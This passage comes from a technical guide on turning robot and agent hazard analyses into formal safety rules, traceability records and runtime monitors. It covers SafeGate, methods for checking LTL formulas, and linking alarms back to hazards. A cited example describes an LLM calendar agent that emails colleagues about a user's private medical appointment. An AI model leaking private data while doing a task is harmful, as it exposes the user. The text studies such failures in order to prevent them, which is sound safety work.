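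A household robot's hazard analysis is harder to translate than a shop's policy. The shop's software already records who is logged in and which orders belong to them, but the robot has no existing record of who is too close to a hot drink.

### SafeGate's templates

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* avoids having a model write formulas for each task. In its system, SafeGate, the model finds hazards and people write the rules in advance. For a command such as "bring the hot coffee to my daughter", it works like this:

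1. The model carries out the hazard analysis described earlier, whose four categories are physical, psychological, operational and consequential hazards. It also lists missing information, such as the daughter's age.
2. Each hazard is matched to a template from a library that SafeGate's developers wrote, and the general terms in the template are replaced with the coffee and the daughter.
3. A fixed set of rules decides whether to accept, reject or defer the command. SafeGate rejects it if a severe hazard cannot be prevented. It defers if a hazard has no template, if critical information is missing, or if the model is unsure about a critical hazard or whether a severe one can be prevented.
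4. For an accepted command, SafeGate combines the conditions from the matching templates into a safety contract.
5. A planner proposes a series of actions, and SafeGate simulates them one by one to check them against the contract. If the plan still fails after a set number of repairs, SafeGate rejects the command.
6. A monitor checks the contract while the robot works and halts it after any violation.

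A contract has three parts. The kitchen examples are invented.

| Part | When the monitor checks it | Kitchen example |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant, which must always hold | After each action | The lid is on the cup |
| Guard, which must hold before a particular action | Before that action | The daughter has hold of the cup before the gripper opens |
| Abort condition, which must never hold | Before and after each action | Someone other than the daughter is too close to the cup |

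With templates, the model cannot leave out an "always" or reverse an implication. It can still miss a hazard, choose the wrong template or fill the template in with the wrong person. A mistake in a template would affect every task that uses it, though people can check a small library much more carefully than a new formula for every command.

The monitor has two weaknesses in the kitchen. It checks the contract only between actions, so if "carry the cup to the table" is a single action lasting ten seconds, a child can approach and leave undetected. After a violation, it also blocks all further actions, which would leave the robot holding the hot coffee.

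#### What the tests measured

SafeGate's developers tested it on a benchmark of 230 commands labelled safe, unsafe or ambiguous. They compared it with two other robot safety systems, SELP and RoboGuard, and with two language models that judged the commands directly. SELP derives constraints from the wording of a command, and RoboGuard uses rules written in advance.

| System | Safe commands accepted | Unsafe commands accepted | Ambiguous commands deferred |
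|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26% | Cannot defer |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39% | Cannot defer |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |

SafeGate combined usefulness and caution far better than the other systems on clearly labelled commands. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash also accepted no unsafe commands, but they were so cautious that they would have frustrated most families.

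SafeGate did much worse on ambiguous commands, such as a request to bring a bottle from the fridge to someone in the bedroom when the robot doesn't know what the bottle contains. It decided almost three-quarters of these cases without asking, while GPT-4o on its own asked about nearly all of them. This is a serious weakness for a robot that might be carrying medicine or bleach.

The comparison with SELP is not entirely fair, because SELP's designers assumed that the commands it receives are safe. SafeGate's developers also created the benchmark and the templates, which may have helped their system. Accepting none of 100 unsafe commands is compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to about 3%, even for unsafe commands similar to those tested. SafeGate, SELP and RoboGuard all ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model, so a current one might change the results considerably.

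The benchmark covered only the first three steps, up to the decision to accept, reject or defer. The evidence for the contracts and the runtime monitor comes from trials on a real robot, which the developers describe as successful without giving figures. The 0% result therefore applies only to the gate, not to the rules meant to protect people while the robot moves.

### Five checks on one kitchen formula

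Whoever writes a formula, the team can check it in the same way. The order below starts with the cheapest check, which takes a few minutes, and ends with one that needs a simulator or a robot. The correct formula for new movements under UCA-1 is:

G((hot ∧ near) → ¬start)

Suppose an engineer or a language model makes the most common mistake from the surveys and leaves out the "always":

(hot ∧ near) → ¬start

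#### Read it back in plain words

Someone who has not seen the original sentence translates the formula into English, and the analysts compare the translation with the original. A hurried translator would probably write, "If the robot is holding a hot drink and a person is too close, it does not start to move." That sounds right, so the analysts would miss the mistake. An accurate translation would begin, "In the first step of the trace", because the formula applies the rule only to that step.

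People are especially likely to misread a formula that has no "always" in front. In two of the surveys, most of the reading mistakes that involved a missing or added "always" came from a single formula of this kind, which participants read as though it began with "always". A reader can avoid this by stating when each part of the formula applies.

A language model can read the formula, but it should be a separate model that sees only the formula, because the model that wrote it may explain what it intended rather than what it wrote. Newcomb and Ochoa also recommend ltl2timeline, a tool that draws a formula as a timeline. None of these methods can detect a mistake in the original sentence. For example, if the analysts wrote "person" and forgot the dog, an accurate reading of the formula will also omit the dog.

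#### Run accepted and forbidden traces

The analysts describe a few short episodes and decide which ones the rule should allow. A program then evaluates the formula on each.

| Trace | Analysts' answer | Correct formula | Formula without "always" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot holds tea beside a child and waits, then starts to move after the child leaves | Allowed | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| The robot starts to carry cold water past a child | Allowed | Satisfied | Satisfied |
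| In the first step, the robot starts to move tea beside a child | Forbidden | Violated | Violated |
| **The robot's gripper is empty, then it picks up tea and starts to move beside a child** | **Forbidden** | **Violated** | **Satisfied** |

Only the last trace reveals the mistake. A team would miss it if every example began at the moment of danger, so some forbidden traces should start with several uneventful steps.

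Software can find such traces automatically. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) presents PICK, a method that starts from several candidate formulas, which can come from a language model. It can add variants that contain typical human misconceptions. For each pair of candidates, PICK generates traces that satisfy one and violate the other, and a person decides whether each trace should be allowed. The person's answers eliminate candidates until one is left. If none is left, PICK reports a problem. For the two versions of UCA-1, it would generate traces like the last one in the table.

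Prasad and colleagues tried PICK with people who had almost no knowledge of LTL. The median number of traces they had to judge ranged from 8 with three candidates to 13 with nine. This is a reasonable amount of work for one safety constraint, and both parents and analysts could do it.

However, the traces can vary only the predicates in the formulas, so if no formula mentions a dog, no generated trace will contain one. In the traces, the value of "near" is also assumed to be correct, so they cannot show that the camera often fails to detect a crouching child.

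#### Test whether it is vacuously true

A formula is vacuously true on a recording if it holds only because its "if" part was never true. To test this, an engineer can replace the "then" part with "false" and check the recording again. If the formula still holds, the recording contains no evidence about how the robot behaves in the dangerous situation that the "if" part describes.

Without "always", the formula passes this altered test on every evening that begins with an empty gripper, even if the robot later carries tea past a child. A pass should therefore make the engineer suspicious. The correct formula fails the altered test as soon as someone comes close to a hot drink, which shows that its "if" part applied at least once.

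A weaker version of this check tests only whether any trace could violate the formula. The faulty formula passes because the third trace in the table violates it. Neither version can detect a meaningful rule that restricts the wrong thing, such as G((hot ∧ near) → ¬pour), which applies in the right situation but bans pouring when it should ban moving.

#### Test consistency

Next, a solver searches for a trace that satisfies all the robot's constraints together. If it finds none, at least two constraints contradict each other, or one is impossible to satisfy by itself. In three tests, Yang and colleagues gave a robot a task that contradicted its constraints. The safety chip stopped the robot without a violation, while two language model planners that had the constraints in their instructions attempted the task.

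A set of constraints can be consistent and still leave the robot with no way to obey them, as when the toddler sat down beside a robot that had a deadline for delivering tea. Constraints pass a stricter test, realisability, only if the robot can satisfy all of them whatever the people around it do. FRET can pass requirements to other programs that check realisability.

A consistency test doesn't catch the missing "always", because a rule that is too weak rarely conflicts with anything. Removing "always" can even make a failing test pass.

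#### Inject faults

Finally, the team makes the robot act unsafely on purpose, in a simulator or with a mannequin and lukewarm water. They could replace the planner with one that ignores people and have the robot pick up a cup and set off beside the mannequin. A shield with the correct formula would block the movement, while one with the faulty formula would allow it. As with the traces, the run has to begin before the robot picks up the cup, because starting with the cup already in the gripper would miss the mistake.

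Fault injection also tests the parts of the system that engineers assume are working when they run the other checks. For example, freezing the camera image would show whether the team remembered to limit how old the image can be. But engineers can inject only faults they have thought of, and tests with a mannequin don't cover a person running, crawling under the table or grabbing the cup.

### A hazard nobody listed

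Suppose the robot brings tea to an empty dining room and puts it on a tablecloth that hangs over the edge of the table. It goes back to the kitchen, and a toddler comes in and pulls the cloth. The robot satisfied every kitchen formula, because it never moved the cup near anyone, never left the hob unattended and never failed to stop its arm. The formulas could also have passed all five checks, because the checks compare them with what the analysts wrote or expected, and nobody had listed this hazard.

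Only a better hazard analysis can fill this gap, and a language model may be able to help. SafeGate's "consequential" category covers actions that are safe in themselves but leave something dangerous behind. In ten simulated scenarios of this kind, SafeGate blocked every command, SELP accepted one and RoboGuard accepted all ten. All the scenarios were hazardous, so a system that refused every command would have done as well as SafeGate. Still, the result suggests that prompting a model to consider what each task leaves behind could reveal hazards that a fixed list of rules omits.

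When a model suggests such a hazard, the team should send it to the analysts before anyone writes a formula. The analysts may decide that the robot should put hot drinks only in the middle of a table, or that the family should put the tablecloth away, which needs no formula.

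## Tracing each constraint back to its hazard

When the analysts add the tablecloth to their list, or revise an existing entry, someone has to find every formula the change affects. After an alarm, the search goes in the other direction. If the robot refuses to carry tea, an engineer should be able to work back from the refusal to the injury the rule is meant to prevent. Traceability is the set of recorded links that makes both searches possible. Gautham and colleagues note that the functional safety standards IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 require evidence that an assessor can trace from requirements through design to implementation.

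### One complete record

The chain runs from a loss to a hazard, a UCA, a safety constraint, a formula, its predicates, their thresholds, an intervention and finally an alarm. Here is the record for the first of the two UCA-1 formulas, for a robot that has no thermometer:

| Link | Entry |
|---|---|
| Loss | L-1: injury to a person |
| Hazard | H-1: hot liquid moving close enough to a person to scald them |
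| UCA | UCA-1: the robot moves a hot drink when a person is too close |
| Safety constraint | SC-1: the robot must not move a hot drink when a person is too close |
| Formula | F-1a: G((hot ∧ near) → ¬start) |
| Predicates | "hot" is true for every cup; "near" is true if anyone is within distance D or the camera has no reading; "start" is a command to begin moving |
| Threshold | D = 1.27 m, with 0.15 m of hysteresis |
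| Intervention | Refuse the command and give the language model the reason |
| Alarm | A-1a, logged with the time, the measured distance and the version of this record |

The identifiers preserve the connections. Starting from alarm A-1a, an engineer can reach L-1 in a minute or two. But the formula omits much of what the analysts knew, so the record needs further fields for it:

| Lost in translation | Kitchen entry | What can go wrong without it |
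|---|---|---|
| Severity | Serious | Engineers investigate a trivial alarm first |
| Rationale | Tea can spill from a moving cup even if the robot touches nobody | Someone removes the rule after fitting a padded arm |
| Loss scenarios | The camera image freezes; the camera misses a crouching child | Nobody checks that these causes have their own safeguards |
| Assumptions about people | Nobody approaches faster than 1.6 m/s | Nobody reviews the rule when a toddler joins the household |
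| Reason for the threshold | 0.765 m for movement during the stop, 0.30 m for splashing, 0.21 m for camera error | Someone shortens the distance to avoid nuisance stops |

The last two rows reveal a problem with this record. The family already has a toddler, who might run at 3 metres per second. At that speed, the same calculation gives about 1.84 metres. An engineer who found only the number 1.27 in the robot's code would have no reason to question it.

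Some constraints need an extra field in their record. If a team fitted the threshold to data, the record should identify the data set. If the analysts expressed a hazard in terms of one of its causes, as with the airfield robot that stops when its radio link fails, the record should also keep the original hazard. Otherwise, a later reader could assume that a working radio link means the runway is clear.

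### Several hazards, several formulas

The kitchen rules do not fit into a simple list with one formula for each hazard. F-1b covers hot drinks already in motion, F-2 and F-3 cover UCA-2 and UCA-3, F-4 limits braking, and F-5 limits the age of the camera image.

| Formula | H-1, scalding | H-2, unattended hob | H-3, arm hits someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-1a: do not start moving a hot drink near a person | Reduces | No effect | No effect |
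| F-1b: stop a moving hot drink when a person comes near | Reduces | No effect | Reduces |
| F-2: stay until someone takes over the cooking | No effect | Reduces | No effect |
| F-3: stop the arm when a person is in its path | Can increase | No effect | Reduces |
| F-4: do not brake hard with hot liquid | Reduces | No effect | Can increase |
| F-5: keep the camera image less than 0.1 s old | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces |

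F-5 affects H-2 because the robot uses the camera to judge whether anyone is attending to the hob. Suppose the record links F-5 only to H-3, the hazard an engineer first wrote it for. If the manufacturer later fits the arm with touch sensors, someone may delete F-5 as unnecessary and unknowingly weaken the protection against scalding.

The "can increase" entries matter just as much. Constraints F-3 and F-4 conflict when someone reaches across the worktop. A link that means only "related to" would not show this conflict, so each link should have a type. *A Tool for Automated Reasoning About Traces Based on Configurable Formal Semantics* (2024) presents Tarski, a program that lets engineers define their own types of link and can then check the links for consistency and infer missing ones. The kitchen team might define "reduces", "can increase" and "detects a cause of".

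#### Monitors at several levels

One hazard often needs several formulas because it has several causes. In their study of a car's emergency brakes, Gautham and colleagues assign each cause to a level of the system and give each level its own type of monitor. Data monitors check the signals from sensors and actuators, network monitors check how messages travel between components, and functional monitors check whether a controller responds correctly to its inputs.

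The table shows how the monitors responded to the corrupted braking signal described earlier, which made the car accelerate and brake at once.

| Cause | Monitor | Raised an alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| The speed controller ignores the braking signal | Functional, at the speed controller | No |
| Messages arrive late | Network | No |
| The braking controller does not update its signal | Functional, at the braking controller | Yes, well before the distance became unsafe |

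The two monitors that did not trigger are as useful for tracing the hazard as the alarm, because the combination points to the braking controller. A single monitor on the distance would have detected the hazard but not its source.

In their other simulation, an attacker's injected messages delayed the distance readings. The network monitor raised an alarm first, followed by a functional monitor that requires the car to be slowing down whenever the time to collision is shorter than the time needed to stop. An engineer who saw only the functional alarm might have spent days examining a braking algorithm that had no fault, so the log should record the order of alarms as well as their names.

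Their links to hazards are inconsistent, though. In their list, H-1 is an unsafe distance and H-2 an inappropriate speed, but one scenario labels an unsafe distance H-2. They also link the failure to brake before an imminent collision to H-2 alone, so anyone who searched the UCAs for causes of an unsafe distance would miss the most obvious one. The limits for message delay and deceleration appear only as symbols, so a reader can't trace them to a reason.

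### When the link is right and the meaning has changed

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to a software agent that resolves calendar conflicts. The agent can list and update events and send email. In the paper's example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at noon, when they already have a meeting with a colleague, Bob. The agent moves the meeting to 3 pm and discloses the appointment in its email to colleagues.

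To find the losses, Doshi and colleagues list the people affected and what each of them values, then invert those values. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The people invited to an event value timely communication, so another is late news of a change. These losses lead to two requirements, and each requirement leads to a specification:

| | Requirement | Specification |
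|---|---|---|
| Notification | After updating an event, the agent promptly notifies all other attendees | Each update is directly followed by one email to every attendee |
| Privacy | Emails contain only essential details (time, location, title and description) and nothing private unless the user authorises it | Event details, and anything derived from them, are private to non-attendees; no email contains data private to its recipient |

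"Directly followed by" doesn't capture "promptly" because it constrains the order of actions, not the time between them. If the agent moves Bob's meeting, does nothing for three hours and then emails him, it satisfies the specification because no other action came in between. If it moves two meetings and emails everyone within five seconds, which most attendees would prefer, it violates the specification because the second update came before the first email.

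The specification's privacy rule is looser than the requirement in two ways and stricter in one. It drops the word "essential", so the agent may include a meeting's entire history in its emails, provided the recipients are allowed to see it. It also doesn't always cover the requirement's own example of private information, a personal reason for the change. If the user mentions that reason in conversation with the agent, it is not an event detail, and nothing in the specification makes it private. The rule is stricter about the new time. The agent chose 3 pm because of the private appointment, so on a literal reading that time is derived from private data, and the agent needs the user's confirmation before telling Bob.

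Both links are still correct. The rule about the order of emails comes from the notification requirement, which comes from the loss that attendees suffer, so a program that looks for missing links would find none.

Doshi and colleagues also checked a model of the agent with the Alloy Analyzer, which examines every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. It quickly found private data reaching an outside email address when the rules were absent, but found no violations once they were added. The agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify people under the rules. This is good evidence that the rules block the leaks in the model. However, Alloy only checks behaviour against the specification, so it would not flag the three-hour delay. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the software to enforce the rules on a working agent.

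Meaning can change again when engineers choose how to intervene. Doshi and colleagues propose four kinds of rule, which block an action, require it, allow it without asking the user, or make the agent ask first. One cautious option is to block all email once the agent has listed the calendar's events. But the agent presumably has to list them to find a clash, so this would also block the notifications that the other specification requires.

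A practical remedy is to record, beside each link, a trace on which the requirement and the formula disagree. For the notification rule, the three-hour gap and the pair of meetings are two such traces. The analysts can then accept the difference or ask for a better formula, such as G(update → F[0,300] all_notified), which sets a five-minute limit. This is closer to "promptly", but someone now has to justify the limit.

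### What tools can maintain

Analysts can keep these links in a spreadsheet, but the number of entries grows quickly. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) calculates that a small system with 20 control actions could have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. MIT's *STAMP Tools* lists 18 programs that can help but doesn't assess them.

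Four tools show how much of the chain software can maintain. *Tool Support for System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Petzold and von Hanxleden, 2022) presents PASTA, in which analysts write the analysis as text and the program draws the connections. *XSTAMPP* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner) describes a tool of the same name that stores the analysis in linked tables. The framework from Raeisdanaei and colleagues represents each entry as a Python object. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the analysis inside a fixed structure.

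| Tool | Links | Automatic checks |
|---|---|---|
| PASTA | Losses through to loss scenarios; UCAs to LTL formulas | Entries that nothing refers to; control actions without a UCA |
| XSTAMPP | Safety requirements to LTL formulas and test cases | Matching names; whether a model satisfies the formulas |
| Python framework | STPA entries to software components | Components without a safety responsibility; possible missing links |
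| Tetteh and colleagues' tool | Losses to constraints; rules for the tool itself to its code | UCAs without a hazard or constraint; rules without code |

Going by these descriptions, none of the four records the reason for a threshold or links a runtime alarm to its hazard. A team would have to add fields for both itself.

PASTA is the most convenient tool for following links by eye. In an analysis with about 100 UCAs, the full diagram was too crowded to read, but filtering by control action reduced it to two UCAs and the entries connected to them. Petzold and von Hanxleden planned to trace each formula that fails a model check back to its UCA.

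XSTAMPP's links go further, down to individual tests, but they depend on matching names. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's test generator compares the variables in the analysis with those in the model and stops if a name does not match. This catches some spelling mistakes, but perhaps not those in a variable's values, such as the train position that their printed example spells "Aligned" in one place and "Aligend" in another. The check also cannot detect a formula that uses valid names but has the wrong meaning. The tool would therefore link the train door formula that gives the door's state as "closed" instead of "open" to the right requirement.

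Language models can suggest links that people have missed. Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave a model 75 pairs of hazards and losses from examples in the STPA Handbook and asked which were linked. Its answers matched the handbook on 66 pairs. They included every link in the handbook and nine more. At least one of the nine seems to be a real omission from the handbook, which doesn't link a bystander's unnecessary exposure to radiation with the loss "physical injury to a patient or nonpatient".

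This result is weaker than it seems, because the model may have seen the handbook in training. For one of the five systems, it also linked every pair it was given, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored the same. People still have to judge each suggestion, and they can be lenient. Of the 50 loss scenarios the model wrote for an aircraft's brakes, 22 concerned hazards from unrelated examples, such as a satellite that cannot collect data, yet the reviewers rated all 22 "correct and useful".

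Tetteh and colleagues' tool prevents missing links by creating an empty slot for every combination of controller, control action and UCA type. The language model has to fill each slot or explain why the type does not apply. Each UCA then gets a slot for a constraint. When the tool analysed its own design with Claude Opus 4.8, all 156 UCAs had a hazard and a constraint. Tetteh and colleagues point out that the structure guarantees this result. The model marked no slot "not applicable", although "stopped too soon" makes little sense for an action such as emailing a report, so some of the 156 entries are probably padding.

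The same analysis yielded eight rules for the tool itself, such as logging every call to a language model. A file links each rule to the code that enforces it, and an automated test fails if that code does not exist. Passing the test does not show that the code works.

The kitchen team could run a similar test each time it updates the robot's software. The test would fail if a formula in the monitor had no record, or if a record referred to a formula missing from the monitor. Tetteh and colleagues' tool also stores hashes, short fingerprints calculated from files' contents, to detect changes to its inputs. The team should store hashes of the perception model and the code for each predicate, because these can change while the formulas stay the same.

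### Two changes in the kitchen

Petzold and von Hanxleden planned to have PASTA suggest which entries to re-evaluate after a change, and Kiel University offered the task as a bachelor's thesis. Until a tool does this reliably, the team has to follow the links itself.

#### A new thermometer

The manufacturer adds an infrared thermometer so that the robot can carry cold water past people. "Hot" used to be true for every cup, but now it is false if the thermometer reads below a set limit. The text of F-1a has not changed, but the robot now makes movements that it used to refuse.

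The team has to reopen the predicate and every formula that contains it: F-1a, F-1b, F-4 and the formulas for handing over a cup. The temperature limit needs a justification and a person responsible for it. The thermometer also creates a new loss scenario, because it measures only the surface it points at, and an insulated mug of boiling tea can be cool on the outside. The 1.27-metre distance can stay because none of its inputs depends on the thermometer, and F-2 is unaffected.

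A less obvious task is to check what else the old predicate prevented. Because the robot treated every cup as hot, it also kept glasses of cold water away from people and was less likely to drop one beside a barefoot child. Nobody listed broken glass as a hazard, perhaps because the rule for hot drinks had prevented such accidents.

#### An alarm in the doorway

The robot is carrying tea through the kitchen doorway when the toddler sits down by its wheels. The robot stops, as F-1b requires, and logs alarm A-1b. Ten minutes later, the child is still there when a pan boils over, and a parent cannot get past the robot to reach the pan.

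The record links A-1b to H-1, and the robot did what the rule required. However, the intervention created a hazard that was missing from the analysis. The analysts add H-4 (the robot blocks a route that a person needs) and UCA-4 (the robot remains stopped in a doorway when someone needs to pass).

A formula for UCA-4 that made the robot move would contradict F-1b, which keeps the drink still while the child is near. The analysts could let the robot back away slowly, but they would first have to add a direction column to the context table for UCA-1. Alternatively, the robot could wait outside the doorway until it is clear. This is simpler and leaves F-1b unchanged, but it doesn't help if the child arrives when the robot is already halfway through.

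| Record | New thermometer | Blocked doorway |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Check for hazards that the old predicate covered | Add H-4 |
| UCAs and context tables | No change expected | Add UCA-4; review the table for UCA-1 |
| Loss scenarios | Add the insulated mug and a dirty lens | Add the child at the wheels |
| Formulas | Same text, but review all that contain "hot" | Add one for doorways; check it against F-1b |
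| Predicates | Redefine "hot" | Define "doorway" and "way clear" |
| Thresholds | Add a temperature limit | Add a distance for "way clear" |
| Interventions | No change expected | Review every intervention that stops the robot |
| Tests | Repeat all that involve a cup | Repeat all that involve stopping |

The thermometer mostly affects records from the predicate down. After the alarm, the team goes back to the list of hazards and works down the whole chain again. In both cases, the team should close the old versions of the records rather than delete them, because an engineer investigating last month's alarm needs the rule that was in force at the time.

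### What an assurance case can claim

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If the kitchen records are complete, the manufacturer can use them to support claims such as these:

- Every UCA in version 3 of the analysis has a formula or another named safeguard.
- The formulas and predicates in the robot are the versions that the analysts reviewed.
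- Every threshold has a stated reason and someone who answers for it.
- In the recorded tests, this version of the robot refused every command to start moving a hot drink near a person.

An assessor can check each claim by following its links, and each claim applies only to particular versions. The blocked doorway adds UCA-4, so the first claim would not hold for version 4 of the analysis until UCA-4 had a safeguard. The thermometer invalidates the last claim, because the robot passed the earlier tests while treating every cup as hot. The manufacturer would have to withdraw that claim until someone repeated the tests, including with an insulated mug.
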